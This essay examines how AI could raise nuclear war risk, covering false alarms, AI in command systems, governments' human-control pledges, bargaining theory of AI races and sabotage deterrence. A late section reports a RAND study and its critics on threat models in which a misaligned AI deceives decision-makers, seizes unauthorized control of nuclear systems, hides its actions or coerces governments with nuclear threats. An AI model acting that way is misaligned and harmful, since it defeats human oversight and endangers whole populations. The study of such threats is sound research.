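A campaign group's *Beginner's Guide to Nuclear Weapons* counts dozens of publicly known incidents in which the United States nearly caused a nuclear disaster by mistake, and notes that people caught every error in time. This record includes too few serious alarms to show that the chance of a launch per alarm is low. Suppose that 20 alarms have been serious enough to reach a country's leaders. If each had a 14% chance of leading to a launch, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none did (0.86^20). By the same reasoning, 100 such alarms without a launch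 would rule out only probabilities above about 3% per alarm, and the number that came anywhere near a launch is probably much smaller than 100.

Survivorship bias also makes the past look somewhat safer than it was, because everyone who studies false alarms lives in a world where none has led to a nuclear war. Secrecy has a larger effect. Petrov's story became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and outsiders know almost nothing about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan or North Korea.

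The famous cases also favour human judgement, because a false signal that a computer discards before anyone sees it usually goes unreported. Nobody outside the warning centres knows how many false alarms machines have stopped, so the cases aren't enough to judge whether people or machines are the better safeguard. The errors entered in different places: a computer's input in 1979, a sensor in 1983 and an undelivered message in 1995.

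### What AI does in nuclear command in 2026

The best-known automated system is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. As the War on the Rocks article describes it, someone first has to switch Perimeter on. If its sensors then detect a nuclear attack, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a relatively junior officer, so a person still makes the final decision. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved", but they have not said how.

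Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But if an accidental or terrorist explosion coincided with a failure of communications, one officer in a bunker would have to decide whether to retaliate, with no superior to ask.

Public information about newer systems is mostly American, and it includes more plans than working systems:

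| Function | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | In use: semi-automated systems, with people interpreting the results |
| Defending nuclear command networks against hackers | In use to some extent in the United States |
| Analysing intelligence and planning conventional operations | In use, including in the 2026 war with Iran |
| Removing false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing software for this in 2024 |
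| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | The Pentagon announced plans in September 2026 |
| Recommending a nuclear strike to a leader | No confirmed use |
| Launching without a human decision | No confirmed use |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the warning systems and the two projects to improve them. The Northrop Grumman software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

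Analysts disagree about how fast AI is moving into nuclear command. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of their argument from two years earlier, Scharre and Depp say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues in areas such as cybersecurity, but the department is focused on planning, intelligence and office work. The publicly known uses fit Scharre and Depp's account better, at least for the United States. Far less is known about Russia and China.

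AI in conventional systems can also affect nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI used for intelligence analysis or targeting can affect how leaders interpret a warning or an enemy's intentions. A government could keep AI out of its launch systems and still base a nuclear decision on an AI-written report.

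### A false report about a Chinese ship

A similar incident, without nuclear weapons, happened in the spring of 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cites sources who say that a report circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write the report, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

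Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction, which is a stretch, because China would have had to respond with force, the fighting become a nuclear war, and that war kill everyone. But the incident is good evidence that many people can pass along a false report written by AI before anyone checks it. In 1979 officers could ask the satellite and radar stations whether missiles were in the air. No equivalent sensor can show what a ship is carrying, so someone has to go back to the original intelligence to check.

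### How AI could make a false alarm worse

Kimball warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, though faster analysis could in principle leave more. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of six, a leader gains five minutes to think. But an enemy that also uses AI might move faster, and commanders with a quick answer may feel obliged to act on it. Whether leaders gain time therefore depends on how governments use the minutes saved.

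Undue trust in machines, or automation bias, is better documented. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. War on the Rocks notes that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the automated systems they were supposed to control. Scharre and Depp argue that nobody can watch a machine for hours and then reliably take over at the moment it fails. Petrov had some advantage because he already distrusted his equipment. An officer would find it much harder to overrule an AI that had been right a thousand times.

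Backup systems protect against error only if they fail for different reasons. The United States requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a missile attack. Suppose that two AI systems each misread 1% of ambiguous signals. If their errors are independent, both will misread about one ambiguous signal in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's errors are shared because both learned from the same data, both will misread about one in 900. Scharre and Depp suggest asking whether nuclear operations need two systems trained on different data with different algorithms, partly to guard against an enemy who feeds one of them false signals.

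Training data can be a problem even without enemy interference. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges. Developers can train a warning system on thousands of test launches and satellite launches, but no country has recorded a large nuclear attack. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, submarines leave port and mobile missiles leave their bases, sometimes only as a precaution. A system trained on peacetime data could treat these movements as abnormal when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

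Accurate information can also mislead. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move. A worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparation, although the detection doesn't show why the launchers are moving. Scharre and Depp raise the same problem with a system that detects a missile being fueled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but a report of "preparing to launch" already includes a conclusion that may be wrong.

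### What better warning could achieve

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot search that found several hundred works on the subject published since 2022. Excluding the views of the US military and work on arms control, most were negative. These results measure opinion rather than risk, and the possible benefits of AI in this area are substantial.

AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real missiles, or recognise when strange readings come from a faulty sensor. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, so this could be valuable. In 2024, Scharre and Depp argued that well-designed AI could also strengthen deterrence by making surprise attacks harder and helping a country's forces survive one. Their 2026 review still describes both opportunities and risks. Neither has been tested much, because the Pentagon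 has given nuclear AI a low priority.

Fewer false alarms would not automatically mean less risk. As an invented example, suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching in response. The annual risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1%. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but leaders trust the new system so much that the chance of a launch rises to 1 in 50, the annual risk doubles to 0.2%. The risk falls only if AI reduces the number of false alarms by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a launch in response to each one.

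Trust in the new system should grow slowly because real surprise attacks are so rare. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, about one in 1,000 of the old system's alarms would be real. The new system would improve that tenfold, but about 99% of its alarms would still be false.

Slovic and Lin doubt that accurate information would be enough, even without false alarms. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no more American deaths. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million. Support was 31.6% for the strike with the lower death toll and 27.6% for the other, although it would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the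 number of victims.

Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for using nuclear weapons at all rose to 40%, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. A survey of the public is a poor guide to how a president would act in a crisis, but the result suggests that an AI system could influence a nuclear decision by choosing which options to list, even if every figure it gave was correct.

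### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, repeated in May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
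| France | 2022, recalled in 2026 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | The same, plus "human political control" of its weapons at all times |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | 2024 and 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; all relevant weapons systems |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
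| Pakistan | 2024 summit declaration | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

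Some promises of human control cover only the decision itself, while others also cover the information behind it. India could let AI write every warning assessment and still keep its promise if a person made the decision. The American promise appears to require human involvement earlier in the process. Congress asked for less in the defence law for 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions but does not cover how the president is informed. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear legal definition.

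The most important joint statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. However, the commitment is a single sentence that defines no terms and provides no way to check that either side complies.

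Two years later, the two countries reached a broader but vaguer understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The article relies on his remarks to the broadcaster CNBC and quotes no written agreement. Bessent did not define a major operation or say what involvement would require. Even Perimeter would meet the requirement as he worded it, because a junior officer makes the final decision.

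### What human control would have to mean

The Pentagon has defined a person as "in the loop" when a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. Someone "on the loop" can stop an automated action but doesn't have to approve it. These definitions are clear enough for a missile battery but less useful for a president, who can personally authorise a strike after AI has shaped everything they know about the attack.

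Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries more about the information leaders receive than about the launch order. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he warns that AI throughout the system could give leaders false confidence in it. Scharre and Depp list practical questions that the promises leave open. May an officer pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must the officer study the evidence and reach an independent judgement? Do analysts see the raw data or only the conclusion? Is the person there to catch failures, or to take part in the analysis from the start?

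Failure to check targets has already killed civilians in conventional war. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, Agahi reports. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that the American military missed a note that one of those targets was a school. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had been declining as a profession for two decades. Requiring a person to approve each strike offers little protection if too few people have the skill or time to check the target.

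Human control would therefore need trained staff, access to the original data, and enough time to question the machine's output. Governments could test for this by feeding false warnings into exercises and measuring how often officers reject them. They could also ban certain designs. Scharre and Depp want the United States to rule out its own version of Perimeter and to keep nuclear weapons off drones that can return to base. A drone could go on patrol with a nuclear weapon before anyone had decided to use it, whereas launching a missile is a decision to attack. The American military has lost control of drones before, including a secret one that ended up in Iran in 2011.

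The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. This is the easiest of the proposals to adopt because a state can review its own systems without a treaty and without revealing secrets to an enemy. But reviewers are hard to find because few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI.

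Agreements between states would be harder. Kimball proposes a binding commitment to human control, as well as technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Chatham House suggests extending the Biden-Xi pledge to all nuclear-armed states, or accepting separate national statements if a joint one is impossible. Inspectors could not easily confirm any of these promises. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a command centre runs, and a government could install new software the day after an inspection.

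Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for rapid retaliation, which would reduce the danger whether or not the other side kept its promises about AI. A leader who doesn't need to launch before the missiles land can wait for radar to confirm or rule out an attack, question the AI's assessment, or find a launch notice that was never passed on, like Norway's. But waiting is safe only if enough weapons would survive an attack, and advanced AI might make them easier to find and destroy.

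## Strategic theory on how advanced AI could lead to nuclear war

False alarms could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted, but leaders could also start one on purpose. Writers on how AI could lead them to do so usually begin with *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can foresee roughly how a war would end should both do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting.

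In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning everything, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better than war under any division that gives each more than $30. The costlier the war, the more such divisions there are, so nuclear-armed states should prefer almost any peaceful deal to fighting each other.

### Why rational states fight

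States have private information about their weapons, plans and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to misrepresent it. A state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, and one that reveals a secret weapon may lose its benefit. Talking therefore doesn't settle which would win. If both states in the example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much.

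States may also be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. No world government enforces their agreements, so a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it.

Fearon considered a third explanation, that some stakes, such as who sits on a throne, can't be divided. He found it less convincing, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases are really commitment problems too.

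The commitment problem matters most for advanced AI. In a hypothetical example of this problem, two states, A and B, share something worth $100 billion a year, and their leaders consider the next ten years. B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but in two years A will have AI that cuts B's chance to 10%. The winner of a war takes the full $100 billion a year for the rest of the decade, and fighting costs each side $200 billion.

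| What B can do | Calculation ($ billion) | Value to B over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 60% of 1,000, minus 200 | $400 billion |
| Split the stake equally for ten years | Half of 1,000 | $500 billion |
| Stay at peace while A grows stronger | Everything for two years, then nothing | At most $200 billion |

The equal split is better than war for both sides, since A can expect only $200 billion from fighting now. But A can't commit to keeping the agreement. After two years, B would lose $120 billion on average by fighting (10% of the remaining $800 billion, minus $200 billion), so A could demand everything and B would give in. Even if A let B have everything for those two years, B would end up with only $200 billion. B therefore does better by attacking at once, even though both sides know they would prefer the equal split.

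This can happen even if B doesn't expect to be attacked. As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

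Nuclear weapons make war far more expensive. If fighting cost B more than $400 billion and A made its most generous offer, B would accept its decline. Relative to what is at stake in most disputes, a nuclear war would cost far more than that. The theory therefore predicts a deliberate nuclear war over AI mainly if leaders think that their state's survival is at stake, or that they can attack without suffering full nuclear retaliation.

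### A rapid rise in AI capability

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to what he calls an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster. He distinguishes two dangers. In "fundamental instability", no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in keeping. In "failure to navigate", such an arrangement exists, but leaders don't find it or don't trust it.

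A takeoff could make commitment problems much worse. States mostly keep their agreements because they will have to deal with each other again and others can punish them for cheating. A state that got far enough ahead might be able to prevent such punishment. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way in every field indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt fears that a state falling behind might see no better option than to start a war before its rival gained that advantage.

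Nobody knows whether AI could provide such an advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives better than even odds that it would if only one country developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are much more doubtful, because the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, and many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. But they think fear of such an advantage could provoke an attack even if the advantage is impossible.

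States would probably also have more private information. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs or what the resulting AI can do. Cotton-Barratt adds that a state with a secret technological lead may be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to respond. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already hacked its systems. Two sides could then go to war, each expecting to win.

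More openness would reduce this kind of mistake, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem. In the example above, both states agree on all the facts and B still attacks. Better information could even show a lagging state how far behind it was.

Leaders may also act irrationally. In a takeoff they would have to make decisions about technology they barely understood, under stress and with no similar cases to learn from. Cotton-Barratt suggests that dictators might hope AI would let them rule without human supporters, which would remove one check on starting an unpopular war. National pride could make it harder for countries to agree to limits on their sovereignty.

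He also offers a rough argument that requires no theory of war. A takeoff would be alarming even if it were as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the risk starts at 0.4% a year, the two possible results are 0.04% and 4%, which average about 2%, five times the original risk. But the size of that increase depends on the factor of ten. If the risk were equally likely to halve or double, the average would be only a quarter higher than the original risk.

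Analysts disagree about whether slower progress would help. Cotton-Barratt would welcome a lasting slowdown but is wary of temporary pauses, which might end in a more explosive burst of progress. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations more stable, because the danger comes mainly from the long period of ambiguity before human-level AI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. Her argument applies better to wars caused by private information than to wars caused by commitment problems, because if one state is going to end up dominant, a shorter wait also gives its rivals less time to negotiate.

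### AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles

A large enough advantage from striking first can also cause war, even between equals. Suppose that in Fearon's $100 example the state that attacks first wins 60% of the time. Attacking is then worth $40, and many divisions still give both sides more than that. If the attacker wins 90% of the time, attacking is worth $70, and no division of the $100 gives both sides that much. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced such an extreme case. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

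Second-strike capability keeps this advantage small between nuclear powers. As missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, the United States, Russia and China put some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which an attacker would have to find first. AI might help an attacker find these weapons by combining images and other sensor data faster than human analysts can, or by running drones that search on their own.

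*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held with nuclear specialists and AI researchers in 2017. Participants broadly agreed that AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed about how. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, expected the country being tracked to use similar methods to deceive the tracking systems. Others suggested attacking the sensors and communications that those systems would depend on.

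Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight. In RAND's model, an attacker would need about three to five warheads from long-range missiles to be confident of destroying one launcher, so 100 launchers would take 300 to 500. An attacker with weapons based nearby could use fewer. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance, which inspectors could check more easily than software.

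The attacker would also need an extremely high success rate. The table shows what would happen to 100 hidden launchers if the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The launchers' chances of survival might not be independent, since a new detection method could expose all of them at once, or a good countermeasure could save most of them. Submarines are even harder to target because seawater blocks light and most radio waves, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

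A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on the chance of success. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth 9,100 when the chance of success is 10%, but only 1,020 when it is 50% and about 20 when it is 99%. An AI system that raised the chance from 50% to 99% would cut the necessary prize fiftyfold.

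*Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to build human-level AI would lack this restraint, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser could not retaliate. That assumption is the point in dispute, since the losing state would still have its missiles unless AI could disarm it.

In the Perry World House volume, Fearon himself contends that human-level AI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, his reason is that states could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country hiding its nuclear forces would probably have advanced AI too, and could use it to design decoys and spot gaps in the search. Rendall and colleagues think it very hard to predict what superintelligence could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That difficulty is a reason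 to distrust confident forecasts that AI will or won't end mutual vulnerability.

Geist and Lohn argue that even an ineffective tracking system can be dangerous if it seems capable, and that a system that nearly works might be worse than one that fully works. A state that fears its weapons could be found and destroyed can build more of them, launch on warning, or strike first in a crisis. Workshop participants expected the riskiest time to be just after AI made a new capability possible, when nobody yet knew its limits.

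Some of these reactions have already begun. Geist and Lohn believe Russia lost confidence in its mobile missiles and returned to large silo-based ones, which it might have to launch during an attack to avoid losing them. China's build-up may have a similar motive, if Zhang is right that Beijing is worried about its ability to launch a second strike. In both cases, concern about American capabilities changed nuclear forces long before anyone could reliably find a hidden launcher.

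### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack might deter states from trying to dominate their rivals with AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, others could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physical attacks on its data centres.

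They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks. To keep that situation stable, they favour inspections, data centres far from cities, and a shared understanding of how each side would escalate.

MAIM would not remove Fearon's commitment problem. It relies on states being willing to make a limited preventive attack, and the earlier example shows why they might be. Suppose B now receives half the stake, or $500 billion over ten years, and sabotage would certainly stop A's AI project. If a nuclear war would cost B $5,000 billion, B would accept a risk of up to about 5% that the sabotage led to one, rather than let A pull ahead. That is more than ten times the average estimate of the annual risk of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. If A believes the threat of sabotage and holds back, nobody has to run that risk.

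Critics doubt that A would believe the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. In nuclear deterrence, the victim retaliates after an unmistakable explosion, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on an uncertain estimate of what a computer program will soon be able to do.

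MAIM could also become less stable as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible, and AI projects might become resistant to cyberattacks. States would then have only the threat of missile strikes. By the same reasoning, MAIM is safest while projects are easy to sabotage, but every developer has reasons to make its project harder to sabotage, such as preventing theft.

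Whether anyone would attack also depends on what leaders expect superintelligence to do. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects arguments for and against each premise of the theory. The first premise is that China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which the paper defines as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. If Chinese leaders don't expect anything so extreme, they have much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

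Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government fighting a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

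The belief that leaders will dismiss the idea now looks less safe. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could turn a crisis over the island into a war that neither side planned as an attack on AI.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from the same premises but conclude that states would do better to cooperate. They argue that racing to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and states know this. Those are also the conditions in which a race is most likely to cause a war. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show how states could trust each other to stop.

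Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by showing restraint and convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals would not have to trust it completely, because they would be unsure about other things too. If a rival saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy the rival's government, the rival would put the overall risk at 12.5%. Lowering only the last figure to 20% would reduce the overall risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

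Credible promises would still be hard to make. A dominant state could gain enormously by breaking a promise, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an enemy. Leaders and their aims also change. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They note that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power, so a promise that covered only the government's own systems might not reassure anyone.

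A rising state could instead give up some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory used to let rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. Cotton-Barratt similarly proposes early agreements on AI to share power as well as wealth, because many governments would not accept money alone. He also hopes that AI could inspect weapons programmes without revealing their secrets, and perhaps one day enforce treaties. But he expects the risk to rise before there are tools that both sides trust.

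### Could an AI use nuclear weapons to kill everyone?

In all these scenarios, governments start the war. A misaligned AI might also try to start one. In May 2025, a RAND team published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, through nuclear war or by other means. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assessed only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

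The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes to nuclear use that a RAND team considered. A government might deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI might gain control of nuclear systems without authorization. The team found no plausible way for any of these routes to cause extinction under existing constraints.

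Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. This agrees with the earlier evidence on blast, fallout and famine. Both apply only to present arsenals, and an AI that controlled factories for years could build many more weapons.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction by any method. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions until it was too late, and keep running without people to maintain it. The last would be especially hard after a nuclear war, which would destroy much of the electricity supply and industry that computers depend on. The AI would then have to find and kill the survivors using the machines that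 still worked.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, replied that the study had used the wrong threshold. It argued that an AI would first need to take control, and that conquerors rarely have to kill everyone to do that. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of nine million. The group argued that an AI already in control could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. It also objected that people can't reliably predict the methods of something much more intelligent than they are.

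This is a fair criticism of any general claim that AI is unlikely to cause extinction, but it does little to weaken the finding about nuclear war. An AI that had already won control wouldn't need a nuclear war, and if it hadn't yet won control, a nuclear war could destroy the machines it ran on while leaving people alive to resist it. Rotterdam is also an example of how quickly people may surrender to an army that has already invaded, and it doesn't show how an AI would get into a comparable position.

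Nuclear weapons might be more useful to such an AI as a threat than as a way to cause human extinction. An AI that could credibly threaten a few cities might force governments to give in, as the bombing of one city helped to force the Dutch surrender. Vermeer's calculation about survivors has little bearing on that danger, which would depend on how well states protect their nuclear command systems and whether leaders could recognise a deception in time.

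## How a nuclear war could make later AI more dangerous

A nuclear war that most people or most states survived could still raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by changing who builds advanced AI, how carefully they build it and how much pressure they are under. This could happen only if the war came before advanced AI and some of the survivors were able to build it afterwards.

The effect of a nuclear war on AI risk is the difference between the risk after the war and the risk in the same world without it. Comparing a world at war with one where governments are friendly could overstate the effect, because governments that end up in a nuclear war were probably bitter rivals already and might have raced to build AI anyway.

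In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (2022) distinguishes three ways that great-power conflict could add to existential risk. Tension can undermine cooperation or feed dangerous competition, a war can cause a catastrophe directly, and a war can combine with some other risk. Nobody can observe how AI develops after a nuclear war, so the evidence consists of reasoning and loose historical parallels.

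### Militarised AI and less safety work

States that had just survived a nuclear war would fear another attack. With fewer soldiers and factories, they might see AI as the quickest way to rebuild their strength and might put its development under military control. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from checking the systems, and deadlines would leave less time for testing. If a system was misaligned, its developers would be less likely to find out before they gave it control of weapons or factories.

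Nick Beckstead made an early version of this argument in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He thought superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) adds that wars bring public money for new technology and a willingness to take risks to get it first.

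This pathway needs a surviving state that has chips, electricity, engineers and an enemy to fear. Haste in building AI matters most if alignment is difficult but achievable with enough care. If alignment is easy, a hurried military project could manage it, and if it is close to impossible, even a careful civilian project would fail.

### The loss of trust

States can limit AI by agreement only if each trusts the others to comply or can check that they do. A nuclear war would kill or discredit many of the officials who had negotiated such agreements, and the survivors would know that their enemy was willing to kill millions of people. Each side would then have good reason to suspect the other of running a secret AI programme.

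There is little international cooperation on AI for a nuclear war to destroy yet. The American and Chinese statements about human control are short and are not backed by inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that the superpowers took decades to develop strategies and procedures for managing nuclear risk, and that nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people. A war might do more harm by preventing agreements that governments would otherwise have reached. But if only one state capable of developing advanced AI survived, it would have nobody to race against, and this pathway would disappear.

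### What earlier wars did to weapons research

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of war militarising a science. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. It began because of fears of a German bomb, but continued after those fears ended. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

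Before the first nuclear test, the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and concluded that it could not. Scientists working in secret and in a hurry can therefore still take a risk seriously when it threatens them too, as misaligned AI would. But AI developers have no equivalent calculation that would show a system is safe.

The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme after Hiroshima and tested a weapon in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Wartime secrecy failed to preserve the American monopoly and gave the Soviet leadership another reason for distrust. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

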